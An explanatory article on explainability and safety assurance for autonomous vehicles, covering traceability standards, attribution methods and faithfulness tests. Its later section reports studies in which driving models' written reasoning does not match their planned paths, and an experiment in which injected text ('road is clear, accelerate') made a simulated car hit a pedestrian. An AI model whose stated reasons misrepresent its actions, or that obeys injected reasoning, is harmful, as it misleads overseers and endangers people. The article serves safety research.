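# Explainability in the safety assurance of autonomous robots

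## What safety assurance asks of a robot, and what explanations are meant to add

Safety assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This has become harder for autonomous robots, which choose their own actions based on sensor data, as machine learning has replaced hand-written rules. Many researchers propose explanations as a remedy. An explanation here is an account of why a robot did or will do something, in terms a person can use. They claim that robots that come with explanations will be safer and easier to accept. Most of the published argument concerns self-driving cars, though little of it is specific to cars.

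### One decision at a crossing

A car approaches a marked crossing as a woman steps off the kerb. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) divides the driving task into stages, starting with perception, in which software combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to find the road surface and the objects on it. Localisation works out where the car is. The planner, which chooses the next path or action, decides to yield and computes a trajectory that ends before the crossing. Control turns that trajectory into braking and steering.

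Now suppose the car fails to stop. The perception system may have missed the woman, the planner may have predicted that she would wait even though the car had detected her, or the plan may have been right but the braking late. These failures look the same to a bystander, but each needs a different repair, which is the simplest reason for wanting to know why a robot acted as it did. Some developers merge perception and planning into one "end-to-end" network. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, point out that engineers can trace an error to its source more easily when the stages stay separate.

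### From a hazard to a line of code

ISO 26262, the main automotive standard on malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, defines safety as "absence of unreasonable risk". Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, describe how engineers apply this definition. A hazard is a state or event of the system that can lead to a crash, such as following another vehicle too closely. Engineers list the hazards, rate the risk of each, and set safety goals to address them. They then refine the goals step by step into requirements for individual pieces of hardware and software.

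At the crossing, the hazard might be that the car enters while someone is on it. After several steps, this might lead to a software requirement that the planner request a stop whenever perception reports a person within a given distance of the crossing. A programmer writes a function for that rule, and a reviewer checks it against the requirement. A test puts a simulated person at that distance and checks that the stop request appears, and later tests repeat the check in the whole car. Anyone who doubts the car's behaviour can trace the hazard down to a few lines of code and back up through the test results.

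All of this is verification, which checks that a system meets its specification. Validation checks that the specification suits the system's real use. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a requirement that assumes pedestrians always use the dedicated crossings. A car could meet that requirement and still hit someone crossing elsewhere. The results of both checks apply only within the operational design domain, the conditions (roads, weather, speeds, sites) in which the system is meant to work. For example, success on dry city streets is not evidence that a car will be safe in snow.

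A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm that occurs when nothing has malfunctioned, such as when a detector works as its developers built it but still misses a person in a dark coat.

The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Most system-level standards and frameworks for autonomous vehicles call for one in some form, according to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020). Salay and Czarnecki stress that ISO 26262 relies on rigorous development to bring the software's error rate down to an acceptable level, more than on measuring that rate. The approach therefore depends heavily on people being able to understand what they have built.

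### Where a learned component breaks the trace

A learned component is a part of the robot whose behaviour comes from training data. Nobody can write down a complete rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so developers train a network on examples instead of writing a specification. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set is a poor substitute because a specification covers a potentially infinite range of cases, while a training set is a finite sample that often has few examples of the rare situations where people get hurt. Street conditions can also change over time, so that the data no longer represents them.

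Training also removes the readable code. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) illustrates the problem with the requirement used above, stopping for crossing pedestrians. If the implementation is a deep network with hundreds of millions of weights, it is unclear whether the trace link should point to particular parts of the network or to the training images, perhaps a million pictures of people crossing roads. Bloomfield and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is to group training and test data by hazard so that developers can trace a requirement at least to data. Tracing the requirement further, to a specific response or line of code, is likely to be impossible, so nobody can be sure that the network fully covers the dangerous cases.

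Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the verification methods (such as inspections, walkthroughs and static analysis) and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262 remains usable when software is unreadable or has no specification. They gave double weight to methods that the standard highly recommends and averaged the scores over its four risk levels. By this measure, 50% of verification and 52% of testing remain usable when the software is readable but has no specification. When the software has a specification but is unreadable, 97% of testing remains usable, but only 26% of verification does.

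These are shares of methods in a standard, and they carry no information about how many faults each method would catch. But they do locate the loss. Opacity takes away the checks in which a person reads the software and leaves nearly all the checks in which a person runs it. An engineer who trusts testing to carry the safety argument therefore has much less reason to want explanations than one who trusts inspection. (A pedestrian detector usually lacks both a specification and readability, a combination that neither score covers.)

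Explanations might restore the ability to review a system by reading its logic. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that a person walking through a trained pedestrian classifier could spot "bad logic" even without a specification, since everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians. This works only if the explanation shows the logic the classifier actually uses. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 requires traceability from requirements to design, and that nobody has yet proved interpretability methods complete enough to provide it. Bloomfield and colleagues propose compensating for the missing traceability with more testing, repeated after every change.

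### What counts as an explanation

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) adopts a broad definition. An explanation is any information presented intelligibly as a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome, whether in text, speech or pictures. A heat map over a camera image and a sentence on a dashboard both qualify. The paper sorts explanations partly by the question they answer, such as why the car braked, why it did not change lane, or what it would do if the light were red.

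An explanation can be local, covering a single decision such as why a robot stopped at a particular crossing, or global, covering how the model decides in general. *D'BEAST* (2026), a framework for driving agents that learn in simulation, gives a global explanation of behaviour at a pedestrian crossing and a local one that compares the agent's preference between two actions with and without one bad experience in its training log. A crash investigator needs a local explanation of the crash, while an assessor who signs off a fleet needs an explanation that also holds at crossings the vehicles have not yet encountered.

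Most of the safety argument depends on the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations. A faithful explanation names what actually produced the decision, while a plausible one only has to sound right. Suppose the car at the crossing brakes and the display highlights the woman, but the network had in fact reacted to the brake lights of the car in front. Any engineer would accept the explanation because it is plausible, yet the next time there is a pedestrian and no car ahead, the vehicle may not stop. Kuznietsov and colleagues raise this problem for attention weights, which are numbers inside a network that researchers often present as showing what it "looked at". They warn that such explanations can lead people to rely on a system too much or too little.

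They also separate explaining a decision from justifying it. We can justify a decision to stop by showing that a person was there and the law required it, without knowing how the software reached that decision. Such a justification may satisfy a passenger, but it doesn't show an engineer what to repair.

Faithful explanations are easiest to get from a model that is interpretable by design, meaning that a person can read its decision steps. Post-hoc explanations come from a separate method applied to a model that was not built to be readable, and their faithfulness must be tested.

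### The argument in premises

The claim that explanations make robots safer is rarely set out in full. It needs at least these steps:

1. Opaque learned parts hide faults that bear on safety.
2. Explanations reveal those faults to someone able to act on them.
3. That person acts in time.
4. The risk of harm falls as a result.

The claim that explanations reveal hidden faults is the least controversial. But testing reveals faults in opaque software too, so an explanation helps only if it exposes faults that tests would miss, or exposes faults sooner or with less effort. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) instead describes opacity as an obstacle to an assessor's confidence that the model operates as intended. That is true and matters for certification, but an assessor can become more confident without the car becoming any safer.

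Many of the people who might want an explanation are not able to act on it. Omeiza and colleagues divide these people into end users (passengers, auxiliary drivers and pedestrians), technical staff (developers and mechanics), and a third group of regulators, auditors, accident investigators and insurers. A developer can retrain a network and a safety driver can brake, but a passenger in a car without controls can do very little with even a perfect explanation, though it may reassure them.

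Each use of explanations in safety work puts its weight on a different part of the argument.

| Safety function | Who uses the explanation, and when | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | An engineer, during development or after a failed test | The explanation is faithful and exposes a fault that ordinary testing missed |
| Verifying a controller | An engineer or assessor, before release | The readable account matches the controller in every relevant case; otherwise the check covers a different system |
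| Monitoring in operation | A runtime monitor (a separate program that watches the robot and warns or intervenes), within fractions of a second | The monitor catches the fault early enough for braking or a fallback to work |
| Helping operators | A safety driver or remote assistant, within seconds | The person reads it, understands it and acts in time |
| Reconstructing accidents | An investigator, days or months later | The account is faithful to that one event, and somebody then changes the vehicles still on the road |
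| Supporting a safety case | An assessor, before release and after major changes | The added confidence matches a real difference in risk |

This table has no row for passengers because much of the literature on explanations for them is about trust, and trust contributes to safety only when it is calibrated, meaning that people rely on the robot as much as its actual performance in the situation warrants. Omeiza and colleagues note that people under-use a system they distrust and, when they trust it too much, use it beyond what it can do. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2025), in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, caution that transparency and explanations cannot address every factor in trust. The factors they review include personality, culture and news coverage of accidents, which explanations to a passenger cannot change.

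### How the argument grew

The case for explainable robots began with accountability. In *Transparent, Explainable, and Accountable AI for Robotics*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) wrote that automated systems can behave in inscrutable and unexpected ways where human safety is at stake, such as when a Tesla classifies an object as a pedestrian or another car. They proposed a largely legal remedy, in which people affected by such decisions could find out the reasons and regulators would treat algorithms and robots together. They did not claim to show that explanations reduce accidents. They also called for research on two alternatives that do not require a system to be fully transparent, which were certification before deployment and auditing of inputs and outputs.

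Four years later, Omeiza and colleagues applied the argument to driving. They open with the Molly problem, a scenario from the International Telecommunication Union in which an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a girl named Molly as she crosses a road alone, and nobody sees it. An account of what the vehicle detected, and which road rules and signs it acted on, would give investigators clues to the cause. They add that auditors could use explanations to provide an assurance of safety, but they give this use little more than a sentence.

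Omeiza and colleagues compare 20 works in their survey, 12 of which rest solely on what they call unvalidated guidelines, meaning that the researchers designed the explanations from their own experience without a supporting user study. Explanations that answer "why not" or "what if" were rare, as were global ones. Omeiza and colleagues also note that most public driving datasets contain video of the street but no record of the vehicle's internal state, so methods developed on them may not be faithful to any actual vehicle. Explanations drawn from recorded behaviour can still be useful. In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, for example, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) draw theirs from the nuScenes driving dataset and propose using them to assess whether a vehicle stays within legal bounds, which concerns its conduct more than its inner workings.

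### The 2024 systematic review

The fullest attempt to connect explanations with safety is the review by Kuznietsov and colleagues. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and IEEE Xplore in September 2023 for work that combined explanation, automated driving, and safety or trust. To get in, a paper had to propose something concrete, such as a system or algorithm, and had to be motivated at least in part by safer or more trustworthy technology. After two rounds of filtering, 84 publications remained. They sorted the methods into five uses:

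- **Interpretable design**: a perception, planning or control component whose own steps a person can read.
- **Surrogate models**: simpler, readable models that imitate an opaque one.
- **Interpretable monitoring**: a readable model that checks an opaque component's output.
- **Auxiliary explanations**: by-products of the decision process, such as heat maps or generated sentences.
- **Interpretable validation**: readable algorithms that make simulated road users behave awkwardly, to provoke failures before release.

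The review is enthusiastic overall, but it rates these approaches highest for safety when readability helps check the car, and lowest when it helps explain the car's decisions to people. It credits interpretable validation with greatly improving safety, and monitoring with greatly improving "(perceived)" safety. Auxiliary explanations are the largest group and the closest to what most people imagine a self-explaining car would offer, but according to the review they usually reveal too little about the decision to improve safety or trustworthiness. In validation, the readable part is the test generator, and the car can remain a black box. In monitoring, a program does the checking, often without a person reading anything.

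Very little of the case for explanations rests on measured harm. The evaluations in the review's tables used driving datasets, simulators and scripted scenarios, and none compared accident rates on the road with and without explanations. The tables list user studies for seven methods, three in interpretable design and four among surrogate models, but none for the monitoring or auxiliary methods. Kuznietsov and colleagues say that the lack of studies with real stakeholders leaves many of the motivating claims unaddressed.

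Their main conclusion, that explainable AI is essential for meeting the requirements of safe and trustworthy driving, rests instead on lists of requirements from the European Commission's ethics guidelines and the risk framework of the American standards institute NIST. They show that explanations help to satisfy these requirements. But the European list includes transparency, and the NIST list includes "explainable and interpretable" by name, so explainability will look essential when judged against them. The selection of papers also favours this conclusion, since it included only work with a safety or trust motive. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) say more bluntly, in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that automotive researchers had not yet rigorously explored the safety benefits and consequences of explanations, at least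 for end-to-end systems.

The review is also dated. Generative models rarely appear in the papers it found, so it has little on vision-language-action models, which are single networks that take in images and text and output robot actions, sometimes with written reasoning. Kuznietsov and colleagues thought that generative systems might one day explain themselves, and listed this as a topic for further research.

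In the meantime, they propose SafeX, a framework centred on an "explainable monitoring system" between the car and its users. The system answers users' questions with information from the perception, planning and control modules, and it monitors each module's output and returns safety feedback. One variant keeps opaque networks and adds readable models to support them. At the crossing, a second model that works with human concepts would check the pedestrian detections, and a decision tree would check the planner's choice. The other variant builds each module to be readable from the start.

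SafeX is based on the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which several imperfect layers together stop what any one of them would let through. It is a concept that combines methods published by separate research groups, and the review reports no trial of the whole. For the approach to work, the layers must fail for different reasons, which is doubtful for some of the proposed parts. For example, the decision tree that would check the planner was trained to imitate another learned driving policy, so it may have learned any mistakes that policy made about pedestrians.

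## How explanations are produced and how their faithfulness is tested

Some explanations lie on the causal path to an action. The robot computes the action from them, so changing the explanation changes the action. Other explanations come from a separate computation that has no effect on the action, so they can be wrong even when the robot drives well.

| Family | Input | Computation | Output | Place relative to the action |
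|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient heatmap | An image and the trained network | Finds how much the network's output would shift if each pixel changed slightly | A coloured overlay on the image | Beside it |
| LIME | One scene and many altered copies of it | Fits a simple model to the network's answers on the copies | A weight for each feature | Beside it |
| Shapley values | One scene and a stand-in for missing features | Averages what each feature adds, over every order of adding them | A share of the output for each feature | Beside it |
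| Counterfactual | One scene and a different outcome | Searches for the smallest change that produces that outcome | An altered scene | Beside it, though the search runs the real model |
| Concept layer | Sensor data | Predicts human categories, then computes the action from them | A score for each category | On the path, unless other signals bypass the layer |
| Readable model | Features that a person understands | Follows rules, a tree or a short weighted sum | The decision and its steps | On the path if this model drives the robot |
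| Written reasoning | Images, text and recent motion | Generates a sentence, then a trajectory | A stated reason and a path | Partly on the path at best |

### Scoring the inputs

Suppose the car at the crossing brakes. To make a gradient heatmap, software works backwards through the network's layers to compute the derivative of the braking output with respect to each pixel. Pixels with large derivatives show up bright. A variant called Grad-CAM stops at a late layer and highlights whole regions, while guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back, which gives crisper pictures. Derivatives only describe the effect of tiny changes, such as a pixel turning one shade lighter, so they may not show how the output would change if the crossing were empty.

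LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to the network's internals. It hides parts of the scene, runs the network f on each altered copy z, and chooses the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original scene, and Ω(g) penalises complicated models. Usually g is a weighted sum whose weights are the explanation.

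Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. With n features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

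An invented planner has three yes/no inputs: a pedestrian (P), lit brake lights on the car ahead (B) and a crossing sign (C). Its braking request, in metres per second squared, is 3B + 2PB + C. With all three present, it requests 6. The planner has a dangerous fault, because a pedestrian changes the request only when there are lit brake lights ahead.

Adding the pedestrian to an empty scene, or to a scene with only the sign, adds 0. Adding her after the brake lights adds 2, with or without the sign. The formula weights these four cases by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3:

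φ(P) = 1/3 · 0 + 1/6 · 0 + 1/6 · 2 + 1/3 · 2 = 1

The same calculation gives 4 for the brake lights and 1 for the sign, and the three shares add up to 6. An engineer who reads that the pedestrian contributed 1 would conclude that the car brakes at least a little for people. However, the car requests no braking for a pedestrian when there is no car ahead. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula hides this fault by splitting the joint effect of the pedestrian and the brake lights evenly between them.

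LIME has the same difficulty, and its explanation also depends on the choice of π. If π weights all eight combinations of the inputs equally, the best weighted sum gives the pedestrian a weight of 1. If π concentrates on scenes that differ from the original in at most one feature, her weight approaches 2, although the planner and the decision stay the same.

Vision networks need a complete image as input, so "leaving out" a pedestrian means covering her with grey, blur or average colours. The network may not have been trained on such images, so its output on them may reveal little about how it behaves on real streets.

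A counterfactual explanation identifies the scene x′ closest to the original scene x for which the decision f(x′) differs. Suppose any request below 2 counts as not braking hard. Switching off the brake lights ahead cuts the invented planner's request from 6 to 1, while removing the pedestrian cuts it only to 4. The explanation is that the car would not have braked hard if the brake lights ahead had been off, which points the engineer much closer to the fault than the Shapley values do. Because the search runs the real model, this statement is true of the model for that pair of scenes. But several changes may flip a decision, and the smallest may produce a scene that could never occur.

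### Explanations that the action passes through

A concept layer makes the network score the scene on human categories before it chooses an action. The Concept-Wrapper Network for self-driving cars, for instance, uses categories such as "approaching stopped vehicle". If the later layers receive only these scores, the scores determine the action. Designers sometimes add a side channel for information the named concepts leave out, and then the action can bypass the scores. The names can also be misleading, because a "pedestrian" score that rises for brake lights as well will pass information about both to the planner.

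A readable model, such as a decision tree over distances and speeds, needs no separate explanation as long as it controls the robot directly. A surrogate tree imitates the network that controls the robot but does not choose the robot's actions.

Written reasoning from vision-language-action models is harder to place. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write the probability that such a model produces reasoning z and action a from an observation o as

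π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o)

The model first writes the text z, then chooses the action a. But the last term contains the camera images o as well as z, so the action can depend directly on the images. Foutter and colleagues call a model mechanistically faithful only if the images influence the action entirely through the text. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, and the images must not be able to restore the original plan by bypassing the text.

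Some designs do not pass the model's written words to its planner. In the ORION model, the planner receives an internal planning signal instead, according to *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026). The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns more generally that a trajectory can follow a piece of reasoning without resulting from it.

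### Deleting, scrambling and rewriting

The most direct test of an explanation's faithfulness is to remove what it highlights from the robot's input and run the robot again. If a heatmap highlights a woman as the reason a self-driving car braked, but the car brakes just as hard without her, the heatmap is suspect. It isn't necessarily wrong, because the brake lights of a vehicle ahead might have been enough on their own to make the car brake.

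Removing an object from driving footage takes care, because a leftover shadow or reflection can reveal that it was there. Manalu and colleagues had five annotators rate three removal tools. The highest-rated tool, which scored 4.61 out of 5, was the one that also removed shadows, reflections and glare. The researchers then discarded any scene that still showed evidence of the object, such as the red glow of a removed car's taillights.

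Heatmaps can be tested with less effort. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a network stores everything it has learned in its weights, so randomizing the weights should change the explanation. In a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, the gradient explanation is (w₁, w₂), so it changes whenever the weights do. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, either cumulatively across layers or one layer at a time, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In a second test, they trained the network on shuffled labels.

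Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM, called Guided Grad-CAM, did not. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the output of the two methods that failed is independent of both the model's parameters and its training data. An engineer who sees crisp outlines of people and cars in such a picture naturally takes them for what the network has learned. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) compares the effect to an edge detector, which also produces coherent pictures unrelated to the model's decision.

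Later work supports the test but shows limits to what it can prove. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to scrambled weights. For one of them, integrated gradients, the rank correlation between maps made before and after scrambling fell close to zero once the last layer was randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the data and the task. Guided backpropagation also passed on images built for the test, which contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to object detectors, which are closer to what a car uses.

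Passing this test is only weak evidence that an explanation method is faithful, because any image that depends on the weights in some arbitrary way would also change when the weights do. The test is useful for ruling out methods that fail it.

When an explanation lies on the causal path to the action, researchers can edit the explanation and leave the images unchanged. For example, they set the "pedestrian" score in a concept layer to zero, or change "slow down" to "speed up" in the written reason. If the action stays the same, it did not depend on what they changed. The experiment needs controls because any edit to the text may change the action. Manalu and colleagues subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) first removed the model's own text and put it back unchanged, which made no difference in any of 24 experiments.

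### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that most work on post-hoc explanation is misdirected. A post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, people could use it instead of the model. If an explanation is right for nine decisions in ten, it is wrong for the tenth, and its reader can't tell which one that is. Rudin therefore wants developers to build models that are interpretable by design, and denies that they must give up accuracy to do so.

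*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. It says most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. As an example of what can go wrong, it describes how Google replaced the official air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires.

One reply to Rudin's objection is that approximations are useful if somebody checks the result. The objection is much stronger when an assessor relies on the explanation than when an engineer does. An engineer who follows a false lead from LIME loses a few hours of work, whereas an assessor who approves a car because of the same output has relied on a description that does not match the system on the road.

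The other reply is that opaque models can be more accurate. Kuznietsov and colleagues say that opaque methods dominate automated driving because they perform better on tasks such as image processing. They call the trade-off between performance and transparency sometimes acceptable, but concede that it may not exist. Rudin draws examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. A criminal record contains a modest number of individually meaningful facts, while a camera produces millions of pixels that mean nothing on their own. A readable pedestrian detector that misses more people than an opaque one is more dangerous, even if it is easier to inspect. The dispute therefore depends on whether an equally accurate readable model exists for a given part of the robot. That seems plausible for a planner that works from a list of objects and speeds, but much less so for perception.

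### Do driving models act on the reasons they write?

Vision-language-action models seem to make large networks explainable without replacing them, since they produce a readable reason before each action. The best-studied are NVIDIA's Alpamayo models. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes the first of them, in which the network takes in several camera views and the car's recent motion and writes a short "chain of causation" that links what it sees to a driving decision. A second component then computes about six seconds of trajectory, conditioned on that text.

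NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs during training, improved the consistency between reasoning and action by 37%, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that the company has not published how it measured this. The R1 model that outsiders tested had not had this training, according to Manalu and colleagues, but its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, had.

Three independent groups have compared Alpamayo 1.5's written reasoning with the path it plans. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, labelled 150 outputs from simulated drives by hand, first checking whether each reason was sound. A third were not, mostly because the text described something the cameras did not show, such as a vehicle "directly ahead" that was in the next lane. Reasons for lane keeping were sound in 61 of 75 cases, but reasons for lane changes in only 16 of 42. Manalu and colleagues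 examined recorded drives in which the text specified left or right. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, collected a thousand unusual scenes, including accidents, road closures and bad weather, and used a text classifier to extract the stated steering and acceleration.

| Study | What counts as agreement | Result for Alpamayo 1.5 |
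|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | The path performs the stated manoeuvre, in a human annotator's judgement (sound reasons only) | 74 of 100 |
| Manalu and colleagues | The path ends on the stated side | 71 of 155 |
| Wagner and colleagues | The path carries out every stated steering and acceleration action | 16% of scenes |

The results differ largely because the tests use different criteria. A slight nudge to the left on a road that bends right may still end on the right, which the second test would count against the model. The third test fails a whole scene for a single mismatch, though on average 61% of individual actions matched. Even by the most generous figure, a quarter of sound reasons came with a path that did something other than what the reason described.

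Other models show this too. In Wagner and colleagues' scenes, the newer Alpamayo 2 was fully consistent only 14% of the time, although it planned better than any other model they tested. Three models built for robots in general ranged from 3% (Molmo2-ER) to 50% (Cosmos-Reason2). The researchers tested those three on driving scenes, so the results are little evidence of how consistent they would be in a robot arm or a warehouse vehicle.

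Agreement between a model's stated reasoning and its action doesn't establish that the reasoning caused the action. *ORION* (2025) presents examples in which a driving model's trajectory follows its reasoning, and describes the method as having "surprising interpretability". Nguyen and colleagues at Uber found that ORION's stated intentions about speed matched its actions in a driving simulator in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation. But when they replaced its text with a passage that had accompanied braking, the predicted distance over the next three seconds fell by 0.44 metres on average. It fell by 0.43 metres when they shuffled the passage's words into nonsense, and by 0.85 metres when they replaced the whole text with the word "depicts" repeated. The text and the trajectory agreed because both responded to the same images, and the meaning of the words had almost no effect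 on the trajectory.

Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern, with weaker agreement, but the meaning of the text did affect its driving. On an empty simulated road, inserting a reason about a car ahead made the vehicle slow down, and after 5.9 seconds it was 20 metres behind where it would have been. The researchers also inserted "road is clear, accelerate" when there was a pedestrian near the kerb. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, though it always stopped without the inserted text. When a stopped car blocked the lane, the same words had no effect. Alpamayo had trained on real streets and the simulator's images were unfamiliar to it, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of these effects as an upper bound. The direction of the effects matters more, because it means that a faithful reason, one that really influences the driving, can make a car less safe if the reason is wrong.

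Wagner and colleagues seem to contradict this. When they hid the reasoning from the part of Alpamayo 1.5 that computes the path, its planning score rose slightly, from 4.69 to 4.81 out of 10. Replacing the reasoning with gibberish did only moderate damage. But Manalu and colleagues found both results in their measurements. Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text moved its path by an average of only 0.005 metres more than paraphrasing it did. Rewriting the text to state a different manoeuvre moved the path by 0.64 metres, about a fifth of the shift from blanking the cameras. Most likely, the text normally repeats what the path component already gets from the images, so removing it does no harm, but false text can still send the car off course.

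When Manalu and colleagues erased the object named in a reason, the new text always dropped it, but the new path did not always match the new text. The text may also omit the real cause of the path. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites earlier work in which planners barely changed their paths when the images were badly corrupted, but reacted strongly to altered readings of the car's own speed.

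Better training might close the gap between a model's stated reasoning and its driving. Foutter and colleagues, one of whom works at NVIDIA, had an annotator compare 200 outputs of Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. Driving often improved while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a separate driving model with a critic that rewards consistency at five links in the chain from the scene, through the stated reason, to the path. Its outputs were fully consistent 61% of the time, compared with 43% for training on path accuracy alone, but its accuracy was about 4% lower.

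Their proof shows only that a faithful model must be consistent. A consistent model may still be unfaithful, because it may have learned to write text that fits a path it computes from the images regardless of the text. They also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model got both the reason and the path right in 7.6% of them, against 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, a difference of about two scenes. Google's Gemini model painted the hazards, labelled the critic's training data and judged the answers, so any blind spot it has affects the whole experiment.

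Wagner and colleagues tried something closer to Rudin's proposal. They extracted the stated actions from the text and had a simple motion model carry them out, ignoring the path the network had computed, so that the stated actions determined the motion. Planning improved for eight of ten models, most of all for the weak ones. It got worse for the two best planners, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, by 0.39 and 0.37 points, though Alpamayo 2 still outscored the eight models that improved. This method ensures only that the stated action is faithful, because the network may have chosen that action for reasons other than the one it gave.

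## How explanations help engineers find faults

Engineers find most faults by running a robot and watching for wrong behaviour. This works poorly when a robot does the right thing for the wrong reason, because the robot passes every test in which that reason produces the right action. An explanation might help engineers find the wrong reason before it causes an accident.

### Braking because the brake light is on

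A well-known example comes from imitation learning, in which a network learns to drive by copying recordings of human drivers. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network trains on images that include the dashboard, and another trains on the same images with the dashboard covered. The first network predicts the human's braking better on recordings it has not seen, but it drives worse because it has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

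Such a fault can be hard to detect from accuracy on recorded driving. Suppose the driver brakes for 20 consecutive video frames in every 100, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A rule that brakes whenever the light is on is 98% accurate on the recordings, with one mistake when braking starts and another just after it ends. But if the rule controls the car, the car never brakes, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

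De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games, where agents performed worse when the network could see the demonstrator's previous action. To fix this, they trained one network that could run with any subset of its inputs switched off. They then chose which inputs to keep by letting the agent act and recording its score, or by asking an expert what to do in situations where the candidate subsets led to different actions. The method relies on these interventions and doesn't require anyone to read an explanation.

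A heatmap, which highlights the parts of a camera image that influenced a driving decision, could save engineers time in finding a fault. An engineer would be suspicious if it highlighted the dashboard. A fault would be harder to suspect if it highlighted the brake lights of the car in front, because good drivers watch those too. To tell whether the car would also stop for a pedestrian, an engineer needs to know how the planner interprets the pedestrian, which a heatmap does not show.

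### A concept layer inside a working planner

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) is designed to provide this kind of information. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional built it and tested it on a real car. The preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) first described it, and *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

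Motional's planner proposes many candidate trajectories, gives each a reward (a score for how good it is), and follows the best one. CW-Net puts a layer of human concepts just before the reward. In simplified form, for a scene x and a candidate trajectory τ:

z = f(x, τ)

c = g(z), with one score between 0 and 1 for each concept

r(τ) = h(c)

Here f is the main body of the original planner, which turns the scene and trajectory into a list of numbers z that people can't interpret. The concept classifier g turns z into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The last stage, h, computes the reward r(τ) from those scores. Since h receives nothing else, the scene can affect the choice of trajectory only through the concept scores.

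The researchers kept f's weights fixed and trained only the new parts. They trained these parts to match the concept labels and to reproduce the original planner's driving decisions. The training data consisted of 130 million driving scenes, each with several labelled concepts, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

Adding the concept layer changed the driving metrics by less than 1%, according to the preprint. This only partly supports Rudin's claim that readable models need not be less accurate, because only a thin layer near the end of CW-Net is readable and everything before it is still opaque. An engineer can learn that the planner treated the scene as containing a stopped vehicle, but not which pixels or laser returns led to that.

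The explanations are also faithful only to the wrapped planner, in which the concept scores help choose the trajectory. If a company wraps the planner for debugging but deploys the original, CW-Net is only a surrogate model of the deployed planner. The two versions could behave very differently in the rare scenes where faults matter most, even if their driving metrics are close on average.

### The cone, the cyclist and the parked cars

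Motional installed CW-Net in one of its robotaxis, with a safety driver at the wheel and a display showing the concept scores. The car ran an earlier, experimental planner, which Tomov (2026) describes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* as having "notable gaps". Tomov works at Motional and is one of the two senior researchers on the project.

In one test the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed a high score for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. Tomov says the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its past training data, and that the explanation helped the team understand and eventually resolve the problem.

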